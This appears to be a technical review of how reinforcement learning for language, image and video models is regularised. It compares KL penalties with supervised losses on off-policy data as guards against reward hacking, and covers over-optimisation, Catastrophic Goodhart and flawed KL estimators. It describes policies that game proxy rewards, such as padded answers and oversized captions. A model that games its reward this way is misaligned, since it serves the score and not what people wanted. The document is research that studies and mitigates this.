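# Regularising reinforcement learning with off-policy data: a comparison with KL penalties as a guard against reward hacking

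## Learned rewards, over-optimisation and the two kinds of regulariser

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and making the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of language, image and video models use it late in training, after the model has learned to imitate a large body of existing data. The model being trained is called the policy, and it defines a probability distribution over outputs given a prompt. The score is called the reward. Nobody can write a formula for how helpful an answer is or how good a picture looks, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict which outputs people prefer, and use its score as the reward. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

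A reward model only approximates human preferences, and a policy that trains against it for long enough tends to find outputs that score well but that people dislike. The standard precaution is a regulariser, an extra term in the training objective that constrains the policy. Most developers penalise the policy's distance from a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The alternative is to keep training the policy on fixed data during reinforcement learning. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* that fixed data are the better guard, at least for image and video generators.

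### Learning a reward from comparisons

To build a reward model, developers sample two outputs for the same prompt from the model as it stands before reinforcement learning, and a human annotator picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects these choices to scores. It sets the probability that a person prefers output $y_1$ to output $y_2$ for prompt $x$ at

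$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The reward model is often a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over the collected pairs, where $y_c$ is the output the annotator chose and $y_r$ the one they rejected (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The function $\sigma$ converts the difference between the two scores into the probability that an annotator prefers $y_c$. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 88%.

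This is logistic regression on differences in reward, so adding a constant to every score for a given prompt changes none of the predicted preferences. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that the zero point of the score is arbitrary for each prompt.

The more serious limitation is that the comparisons cover the kinds of output the starting model tended to produce, and reinforcement learning moves the policy away from those. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) consider the case where human preferences are too complicated for any setting of the reward model's parameters to match exactly. Fitting then finds the parameters with the smallest error on the starting model's outputs. Once training changes the distribution of outputs, different parameters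 would generally fit better. Collecting more comparisons of the starting model's outputs doesn't help, because even an unlimited number would lead to the best parameters for the starting model's distribution, not the current policy's.

Ackermann and colleagues propose refitting the reward model during training, giving more weight to old comparisons whose outputs the current policy is likely to produce. This improves the reward model, but they acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee the policy reaches the true optimum. Their training objective still penalises distance from the starting model.

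Ye and colleagues similarly assume that most reward models for images and video are accurate only close to real data.

### Over-optimisation and reward hacking

It helps to have separate names for the score that training maximises, the proxy reward, and for what people actually want, the true reward. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call the difference between them the proxy gap:

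$$\Delta(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) - r_{\text{proxy}}(x,y).$$

A gap between the proxy reward and the true reward does no harm if it is the same for every output. It does harm when training moves probability towards outputs with a high proxy reward and a low true one, which is reward hacking. Over-optimisation is the same problem seen over the course of a training run. At first the two rewards rise together, but then the true reward levels off and often falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. All training past that point is over-optimisation. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

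Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, which it resembles. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy can score well on new prompts too, but the score does not quite measure what was intended. Length is a familiar example in language models. Human raters tend to favour longer answers, reward models learn this association, and, as Wang and colleagues describe, policies then pad their answers with repetition and empty phrases.

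Text in images is an even clearer example. Image generators often misspell the words on a shop sign or poster, and developers have tried to fix this by rewarding legible text. *VAR RL Done Right* (2026) describes one such reward. A text-recognition program reads the generated image, and the score depends on how completely the requested words appear and how many single-character edits would turn the text it read into the requested text. The score doesn't depend on the quality of the picture. If the prompt describes a snowy landscape with two words carved into a snowbank, a large caption on a plain background will score as well as the landscape, or better, because the program can read it more easily.

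Ye and colleagues saw roughly this when they used two existing methods to train an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, on a text-recognition reward. The captions grew large and central, and the scenes around them lost detail and realism. Another group's paper, *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025), reports a similar result. In its human evaluation, a Stable Diffusion 3 model trained on a text-recognition reward produced images that followed their prompts better than before training but looked worse.

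This failure has a different cause from the one Ackermann and colleagues analyse. The text-recognition score is a fixed rule that can be accurate about the lettering in every image and still train the policy to produce poor images, because it measures nothing else. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that each image reward is open to hacking because it captures only one aspect of quality, such as aesthetic appeal or agreement with the prompt. Refitting a reward model can't fix this kind of omission, but a regulariser might, because it restrains the policy without anyone having to know in advance where the reward goes wrong.

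To observe over-optimisation, researchers need a measure of the true reward, but human judgements are expensive. A common substitute, which Ackermann and colleagues credit to Gao and colleagues (2023), is a gold reward, given by a large reward model in place of human annotators. Researchers train a smaller reward model to imitate the large one, train the policy against the smaller one, and track both rewards during training.

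### A policy-gradient step

Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy's parameters to raise the average reward of its outputs. Writing $\pi$ for the policy, the quantity to maximise is $J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)]$. The obstacle is that the parameters determine which outputs appear in the average, and the reward itself may be a black box with no usable derivative. The identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$ gets round this and gives the policy gradient:

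$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) \,\big].$$

The policy generates some outputs, and the reward model scores them. For each output, the training program computes the change in parameters that would make that output more likely. It then weights each change by the output's reward, adds the weighted changes together, and moves the parameters in the direction of the sum.

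A gradient estimate from a handful of samples is very noisy. Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces the noise, and any baseline that doesn't depend on the particular output leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that recurs in the image and video work, takes its baseline from a group of outputs for the same prompt:

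$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}.$$

If four images score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is about 0.22, and the advantages are roughly −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. Subtracting the mean removes the arbitrary zero point of a Bradley–Terry score. But the formula has two side effects that matter for reward hacking. If all four images are bad, training still makes the one with the highest proxy reward more likely. And four images whose scores differ only in the third decimal place produce advantages as large as four whose scores differ widely, so small errors in the reward model can cause full-sized updates. Ye and colleagues use these advantages but concede that the method lacks a theoretical grounding. People use it because it stabilises training.

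A policy-gradient step uses on-policy samples, which come from the current policy or from a copy of it refreshed every few steps. Off-policy data come from elsewhere, such as a collection of human-made images or outputs that the reference model generated before training. The reward term always requires on-policy samples, but the regulariser can use either kind.

### The two directions of KL divergence

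The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, and it is not symmetric, so there are two ways to compare a policy $\pi$ with a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\text{Reverse KL:}\quad \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

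$$\text{Forward KL:}\quad \text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

The reverse KL averages over the policy's samples, so it is large when the policy often produces outputs to which the reference model assigns very low probability. The forward KL averages over the reference model's samples, so it is large when the policy has stopped producing outputs that the reference model often produced. Lambert uses the customary label "mode-seeking" for minimising the reverse KL, because a policy can settle on one cluster of likely outputs and leave out the rest. The customary label for minimising the forward KL, which Lambert also uses, is "mode-covering".

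A small example shows how much the direction matters. Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs, A, B and C, and the reference model produces A and B about equally often and C once in a hundred times.

| | A | B | C | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy that abandons B | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 1.57 |
| Policy that takes up C | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.31 |

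If C is the reward hack, the plain-background caption that the original model almost never drew, then the reverse KL seems better at detecting it. It is larger for the policy that takes up C than for the one that abandons B, and the forward KL is five times smaller. The forward KL responds to C only indirectly, through the probability that A and B lose to it. The case for a forward KL as a guard against hacking therefore has to rest on a practical worry about the 0.01 that the reference model assigns to C, not on the formulas alone. Computing the reverse KL requires the reference model's probability for whatever strange output the policy has just produced, and Ye and colleagues contend that this probability is unreliable for such outputs because the reference model was trained on hardly anything like them.

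### From forward KL to a supervised loss

The forward KL has a property that makes it easy to use. Put a dataset with distribution $p_{\text{data}}$ in the place of the reference model and split the logarithm:

$$\text{KL}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\log p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big].$$

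The first expectation does not depend on the policy's parameters, so it is constant during training. The second, with its minus sign, is the negative log-likelihood of the data, which is the ordinary supervised loss for training a language model to imitate examples. The forward KL and the supervised loss therefore have the same gradient, and minimising the loss on a dataset also minimises the forward KL to that dataset's distribution. This requires only samples from $p_{\text{data}}$, not their probabilities.

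The two regularised objectives then look like this, with $\beta$ setting the strength of the regulariser:

$$J_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

$$J_{\text{data}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[-\log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

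Both objectives have the same reward term. Computing the KL penalty requires running the reference model on outputs that the policy has just generated. For the supervised loss, the developer runs the policy on outputs fixed beforehand and need not keep the reference model in memory. A developer can also use both regularisers. Lambert describes how OpenAI did so for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, by adding a log-likelihood term on pretraining text to a KL-penalised reward. OpenAI added the term to recover lost performance on standard language benchmarks, not to stop reward hacking.

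The effect of the supervised loss depends heavily on which data go into it. Lambert reports a study by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which models forgot less of their earlier abilities under reinforcement learning than under supervised training, and on-policy data explained the whole difference. A policy that trains on its own outputs changes locally, while supervised training pulls it towards the dataset, however far away that is. If the reference model generated the data, the supervised loss pulls the policy back towards its starting point, and forgetting is mostly no longer a worry. Human-made data pull the policy towards a different point, which may be better or worse.

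### Diffusion models

Much of the evidence on supervised losses as regularisers comes from diffusion models, which are widely used to generate images and video. Training adds random noise to a real image over many small steps until only noise remains. The model takes a partly noised image $x_t$, the step number $t$ and the prompt $c$, and learns to predict the added noise $\epsilon$ by minimising the denoising loss $\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) - \epsilon\|^2$, where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's prediction. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. For reinforcement learning, researchers treat this denoising as a sequence of actions. The state is the partly denoised image, the action is sampling the next, slightly cleaner image, and the reward arrives only when the image is finished. Each step has a computable probability, so the log-probability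 of the whole sequence is a sum over steps and the policy gradient applies as before. Both regularisers also carry over. With suitable weights on the steps, the denoising loss equals a forward KL up to a constant, so it serves as the supervised loss. The reverse KL becomes a sum over steps of weighted squared differences between the policy's noise prediction and the reference model's, measured on the partly denoised images that the policy produces.

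### What a fair comparison has to hold fixed

Any regulariser can prevent reward hacking if it is strong enough to prevent learning. With a large enough $\beta$, the policy stays close to its anchor and the proxy reward hardly changes, so a method that shows no hacking may have done no optimising. Giving both methods the same $\beta$ isn't a fair comparison either, because a KL penalty and a supervised loss respond differently to the same change in the policy, as the three-output example shows. It is more useful to compare the methods after each has raised the proxy reward by the same amount, and to test which leaves the true reward higher, using human judgements or, where those are too expensive, a gold reward.

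## Theory: what a KL penalty guarantees and where it fails

The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution, so we can work out what the penalty would achieve with a perfect optimiser. Some of the penalty's weaknesses would remain even then. Others come from an unreliable reference model or from training code that computes the wrong gradient.

### The reward-tilted distribution

For a single prompt $x$, training maximises

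$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Take the reference model's probability for each output, multiply it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. The result is the reward-tilted distribution:

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big), \qquad Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)\big].$$

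Taking logarithms gives $\log \pi_{\text{ref}} = \log p^* + \log Z - r/\beta$. After substituting this into the KL term, the two reward terms cancel and leave

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is zero when $\pi = p^*$ and negative otherwise, so $p^*$ is the unique optimum. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls this the KL-control theorem. When $\beta$ is very large, the optimum is almost the reference model, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, it concentrates on the outputs with the highest proxy reward. The derivation doesn't require the reward to be accurate.

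### What the penalty charges for a rare output

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a prompt has three possible outputs: a good one, an ordinary one, and a hack that people dislike but the reward model scores highly. The reference model produces them with probabilities 0.30, 0.699 and 0.001, and their proxy rewards are 1, 0 and 5.

| | Good | Ordinary | Hack | Mean proxy reward | Reverse KL |
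|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.30 | 0.699 | 0.001 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Optimum at $\beta = 2$ | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Optimum at $\beta = 1$ | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| Optimum at $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.88 | 4.50 | 5.79 |

Weakening the penalty mostly helps until $\beta$ falls to about 1. Over that range, the good output's probability rises from 30% to 49%, and the hack's stays below 10%. Halving $\beta$ again raises the hack's probability to 88% and cuts the good output's to less than a third of its original value. The mean proxy reward rises throughout, which is the pattern of over-optimisation.

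The change is abrupt because the penalty grows only with the logarithm of an output's rarity, while the reward enters linearly. An output that is $K$ times rarer than another under the reference model needs a lead of $\beta \log K$ in proxy reward to become equally likely. The hack is 300 times rarer than the good output, so it needs a lead of $5.7\beta$. Its lead is 4, so it becomes more likely than the good output once $\beta$ falls below about 0.70. A developer who knew these numbers could choose a safe $\beta$, but in practice nobody knows how large the reward model's worst overestimate is.

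The same arithmetic also supports using the penalty. At $\beta = 1$, a one-in-a-million output needs nearly 14 extra points of proxy reward to become as likely as a common one, and an output that the reference model could never produce keeps zero probability whatever its score. The penalty is computed on the policy's current outputs, so it applies to a new hack as soon as the policy starts to produce it. It also requires only a frozen copy of the starting model and no dataset, which is useful when the original training data are proprietary or lost.

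A KL penalty may also reduce the number of human comparisons needed to learn a good policy. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, point out that earlier analyses needed a number of comparisons proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$ to guarantee a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best, with or without a KL penalty. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) credits them with a better bound, in which the shortfall $\epsilon$ shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ comparisons. Cutting the shortfall to a tenth would then take ten times as many comparisons instead of a hundred.

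The shortfall here is relative to the best penalised policy, so the bound doesn't help if $\beta$ was a poor choice. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* also assumes bounded rewards and a condition called coverage, which requires that any policy within a given KL distance of the reference model produce each output at most a fixed multiple as often as the reference does. That multiple can be very large even when the KL is small, because KL is an average over outputs and a large change in a rare output can add little to it. In the example at $\beta = 1$, the KL is only 0.43, but the policy produces the hack 89 times as often as the reference model.

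### Equally likely outputs

Dividing the optimal probability of one output by that of another removes $Z$. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, a method for training image generators without reward hacking, build their argument on the resulting formula:

$$\frac{p^*(y_1)}{p^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

If two outputs are equally likely under the reference model, the first factor is 1 and the proxy reward alone determines which one the policy produces more often. Suppose two images are equally likely and the worse one has a proxy reward one point higher. At $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy produces it 2.7 times as often as the better image, and at $\beta = 0.5$ about 7.4 times as often. A larger $\beta$ reduces the preference but can't reverse it. So a policy can hack the reward without producing outputs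 that are unlikely under the reference model. If the reference model draws plain and detailed backgrounds equally often, a text-recognition reward that scores plain ones slightly higher will shift the policy towards them whether or not they are better, because the KL penalty doesn't measure quality.

He et al. conclude that only outputs with a misleading proxy reward need regularising. Their method penalises roughly the 10% of outputs in each batch whose proxy scores look most inflated compared with other reward models' scores.

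The formula also shows that the KL penalty has a drawback when the reward is correct. If two outputs have equal proxy rewards, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model, so outputs in a style that the reference model rarely produced stay rare relative to equally rewarded ones, however high that reward is. He et al. therefore periodically replace the reference model with a recent copy of the policy.

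Replacing the reference model in this way can weaken the guard considerably, even when $\beta$ stays fixed. Suppose training reaches the optimum at $\beta = 1$, adopts the result as the new reference model, and reaches the optimum again. The two tilts multiply, giving the original reference model times $\exp(2r)$, which is the optimum at $\beta = 0.5$. In the three-output example, the probability of the hack rises from 9% to 88%. Real runs stop short of the optimum, but the calculation suggests that a method with a moving reference model depends heavily on penalising the right outputs.

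### Heavy-tailed reward errors

In the three-output example, the hack's proxy reward is at most 5. The failure can be more extreme if the reward model's errors have no upper limit. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error, and ask how far a policy can raise $U$ while staying close to the reference model.

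What a KL penalty guarantees depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly the probability of extreme values falls. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ eventually falls more slowly than $e^{-at}$ for every positive $a$. Power laws are heavy-tailed and the normal distribution is not. The central theorem is that if $Q$ is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any $M$, however large, and any $\epsilon > 0$, however small, there is a distribution $P$ with mean above $M$ and $\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) < \epsilon$.

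The proof constructs $P$ directly. Choose a high threshold $t$, raise the probability of exceeding it to $c/t$, and leave the relative probabilities on each side of the threshold alone. The mean rises by roughly $c$ or more, because a fraction $c/t$ of the outputs now score at least $t$. The KL is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\Pr_Q(X > t)}.$$

With a heavy tail the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the KL goes to zero as the threshold rises. For example, suppose the reference distribution exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, and $c = 10$. Raising the chance of exceeding 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred adds at least 10 to the mean, at a KL of about 0.15. With a threshold of a million, the mean still rises by at least 10, and the KL is 0.0003. If the probability of exceeding $t$ were instead $e^{-t}$, which is not heavy-tailed, either change would require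 a KL of about 10.

Applying this theorem to language models requires two further assumptions, that each action has a predictable effect and that the reward depends only on the finished output. Text generation satisfies both, since each step appends a token and the reward model scores the complete text. Kwa and colleagues then combine the theorem with its counterpart for light tails, which shows that a policy very close to the reference model can barely change the mean of a light-tailed quantity. If the true reward is light-tailed and errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed, there are policies with a KL divergence near zero, an arbitrarily high proxy reward, and no more true reward than the reference model. These results hold even if the error depends on the true reward.

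The same paper identifies a case in which the penalty works. If $X$ and $V$ are independent and light-tailed, and $V$ has no upper limit, then the true reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero. The tilted distribution makes this plausible, because $\exp((V+X)/\beta)$ splits into one factor for $V$ and another for $X$. Since $X$ and $V$ are independent, the policy gains as much true reward as it would from an error-free reward model. The error also moves the policy, but this neither raises nor lowers the true reward.

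Independence is a strong condition, and the most natural way to relax it, requiring only that the error average zero at every level of true reward, is not enough. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true reward follows a standard normal distribution and the error is large for outputs of middling quality but absent for very good and very bad ones. Selecting outputs for ever higher proxy reward then drives their average true reward towards zero, its value before selection, because a very high proxy reward is more likely to come from a large error on a middling output than from high true reward. The hack in the three-output example is a dependent error of the same general kind, and it does harm even though the reward is bounded.

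Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors by using two open models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. Most of the reward distributions looked roughly normal, and one was ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the mean reward by less than 0.03. The search found no hack like the one in the theorem, which greatly raises reward with little KL divergence, but it covered only a tiny part of the space. Light-tailed rewards also don't strictly prove that the errors are light-tailed.

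The theorem also shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that training on the penalised objective is more likely to increase both the reward and the KL, and that a bounded reward rules out the catastrophe. A text-recognition score has a maximum, for example, so the theorem can't explain the large captions on plain backgrounds. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer a supervised loss. In the numerical example above, the forward KL is only about 0.01 at the threshold of 1,000 and approaches zero as the threshold rises, with both the exponential and the heavy tail.

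### The reference model outside its training data

The calculations so far assume that the reference model's probabilities are reliable. Ye and colleagues doubt this for outputs unlike the training data, though they concede that an ideal reference model would be enough in theory.

The three-output example shows how much can depend on this. Suppose the hack's probability in the original data was one in a million, but the reference model overestimates it at one in a thousand. At $\beta = 0.5$, the optimum then gives the hack 88%, whereas with the correct figure it would give the hack less than 1% and the good output 75%. The penalty relies on these small probabilities, but the reference model's original training would have done little to correct them, because assigning an extra thousandth of the probability to bad outputs increases a supervised loss on real data by only about 0.001.

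Ye and colleagues add that the problem is worse for diffusion models because they build an image over many steps. The policy can depart only slightly from the reference model at each step and still move the partly denoised image far over the whole process. For example, 40 steps with a KL of 0.05 each add up to 2, which is enough to raise an event's probability from 0.1% to nearly 40%.

The reverse KL for the whole sequence is the sum of the per-step terms, so the penalty counts the accumulated movement. If the sum is small, the finished images must be distributed much as the reference model's would be. The danger is that the accumulated shift leads to inputs where the reference model is wrong. The policy and the reference model began as the same network, and on unfamiliar inputs they may make similar mistakes. Their noise predictions would then agree, and the penalty would be small even though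 the image was poor. Ye and colleagues report a result that fits this explanation. In a training run with a strong penalty, the KL levelled off while noise textures appeared in the videos. This doesn't isolate the cause, since a hack that is reasonably likely under the reference model would produce the same result.

### Estimates of the KL and their gradients

A language model has too many possible outputs to sum the KL over all of them, so training programs estimate it from sampled outputs. Several popular ways of doing this push the policy in the wrong direction. For an output $y$ sampled from the policy, let $\ell = \log \pi(y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. Three estimators, k1, k2 and k3, are in common use. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) traces k2 and k3 to a blog post by John Schulman.

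| Estimator | Formula | Average value | Average gradient when used as a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | $\ell$ | Reverse KL | Zero |
| k2 | $\tfrac{1}{2}\ell^2$ | Biased | Gradient of the reverse KL |
| k3 | $\ell + e^{-\ell} - 1$ | Reverse KL | Gradient of the forward KL |

The mismatch arises because the policy's parameters affect the average in two ways. They change the value of the estimate for each output, and they change which outputs the policy samples. For any estimate $k$,

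$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[k] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\nabla k] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[k\,\nabla \log \pi(y)].$$

Automatic differentiation, the standard software for computing gradients, treats the sampled outputs as fixed and supplies only the first term. For k1 that term is $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\nabla \log \pi(y)]$, which is always zero, so the penalty contributes noise and no restraint. For k3 it is $-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[e^{-\ell}\,\nabla \log \pi(y)]$. Since $e^{-\ell} = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$, this equals $-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}[\nabla \log \pi(y)]$, the gradient of a supervised loss on the reference model's outputs. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same three results. (Tang and Munos call the k3 direction the reverse KL, but by the definitions used here it is the forward KL.)

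This matters for the comparison between the two guards because GRPO as commonly implemented uses k3 as a loss, so many language models trained with a nominal reverse KL penalty have had something closer to a forward KL. Tang and Munos regard this as a bug. The extra term $e^{-\ell} - 1$ is there only to reduce noise. It averages zero, so multiplying it by any constant $\lambda$ leaves the estimate correct on average, but doing so also multiplies the strength of the regulariser by $\lambda$. When the objective includes a reward, the policy also converges to a distribution other than the reward-tilted one, and in the three-output example this distribution gives the hack much more probability at $\beta = 1$.

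This matters more the further the policy moves. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems, k3 and the correct gradient gave similar rewards at similar KL, because the two gradients point in nearly the same direction when the policy has changed little. They then trained a model of the same size to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, with a large initial gap between the two. The correct gradient steadily reduced the reverse KL, but k3 made little progress.

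The penalty can also be included by subtracting the estimate from the reward and treating it as a constant when differentiating. This supplies the other term of the gradient. For k1 that term is the whole gradient, so k1 in the reward is correct. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) compared k1 and k3 in both the loss and the reward, on two models with seven and eight billion parameters. Putting k1 in the loss made training unstable in many runs, and putting k3 in the reward made it collapse partly or completely at every strength tested. The other two options were stable, and k1 in the reward gave better models than k3 in the loss. For Qwen2.5-7B with $\beta = 0.05$, the average relative improvement was about 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions outside the training domain. The reward in these experiments was based on whether the final answer was right,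 so they provide evidence about stability and accuracy but little about reward hacking.

Other researchers use different corrections. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, argue for choosing an estimator by its gradient rather than by how accurate its value is. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) adopts k2 for language models that generate text by denoising, after a k1 run in which the estimated KL fell sharply below zero and the gradients exploded. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports k3's value but trains with k2's gradient.

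None of these fixes is exact when the samples come from an older copy of the policy, as they often do in large training runs. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to reweight old samples for each version of the penalty. Shah and colleagues note that exact weights for entire sequences become very noisy as sequences get long, so training programs usually use approximate ones.

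Even a correct gradient for each token can be incomplete. An early token affects which tokens follow, and therefore the KL at later positions. The full gradient for a sequence of $T$ tokens is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\sum_{s=t}^{T} \ell_s\right)\nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right],$$

where $\ell_s$ is the log-ratio for token $s$. Each token thus answers for its own divergence and for all the divergence after it. A loss that handles tokens separately keeps only $\ell_t$ in the inner sum, and in the imitation experiment by Tang and Munos the full version reduced the KL faster. Image diffusion models avoid the choice between k1, k2 and k3, because the KL at each denoising step has an exact formula. But differentiating that formula one step at a time omits the same effect on later steps, so an image model's KL penalty can also be weaker than its $\beta$ suggests.

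## Theory: the supervised loss as a forward KL term, and in what sense it is unbiased

Ye and colleagues describe their method, Data-regularized Diffusion Reinforcement Learning (DDRL), as an unbiased way to combine reinforcement learning with ordinary diffusion training. They prove that maximising its objective gives the data distribution tilted by the reward, the same distribution that a KL penalty would give with a perfect reference model. The theorem is correct, but their training program leaves out a transformation of the reward that the proof needs. Without it, the optimum is a different distribution, which can give far more probability to rare outputs with a high proxy reward.

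### The DDRL objective

The obvious way to regularise with off-policy data is to keep the reward term as it is and swap the reverse KL for a forward KL. Ye and colleagues reject this because the optimum is then no longer the reward-tilted distribution. They change the reward term as well. For a single prompt, the DDRL objective is

$$J_{\text{DDRL}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\lambda\!\left(\frac{r(y) - b}{\beta}\right)\right] - \text{KL}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, \pi), \qquad \lambda(u) = -e^{-u},$$

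with the constant

$$b = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\exp(r(y)/\beta)\big].$$

The constant, written $Z$ in the paper, is a kind of average reward that gives extra weight to high scores. The distribution $p_{\text{data}}$ can be the dataset used to train the reference model or a set of outputs that the reference model generated beforehand.

The function $\lambda$ increases with the reward, but it is very steep for low scores and almost flat for high ones. An output that scores exactly $b$ has a transformed reward of −1. One that scores $2\beta$ lower has −7.4, and one that scores $2\beta$ higher has −0.14. The transformed reward cannot exceed zero, so even an enormous proxy reward raises it by at most one unit above its value at $b$.

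This has a large effect on the hack in the three-output example, where the good output, the ordinary one and the hack have proxy rewards of 1, 0 and 5. At $\beta = 1$ the constant $b$ is about 0.51, and the transformed rewards are −0.61, −1.66 and −0.01. The good output still leads the ordinary one by about 1, but the hack's lead over the good output shrinks from 4 to 0.6.

### From the forward KL to the denoising loss

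The probability that a diffusion model produces a particular image is hard to compute, because many denoising paths can lead to the same image. The probability of a whole path is easy to compute, so diffusion training compares distributions over paths. A data path starts from a clean image and adds random noise in small steps using a fixed procedure, while a policy path starts from noise and ends in an image.

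The forward KL between the two distributions splits into a sum over steps. At each step, the recipe gives a normal distribution for the slightly cleaner image, given the noisy image and the clean original. The policy gives another normal distribution, based on the noisy image alone. When the two have the same fixed variance, the KL between them is proportional to the squared distance between their means, and that distance is in turn proportional to the policy's error in predicting the noise. Adding up the steps gives

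$$\text{KL}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_t,\,\epsilon}\big[\, w_t\, \|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) - \epsilon\|^2 \,\big] + \text{constant},$$

where the weights $w_t$ depend only on how much noise the recipe adds at each step. This is the denoising loss from ordinary diffusion training, so a developer can reuse existing code for the regulariser.

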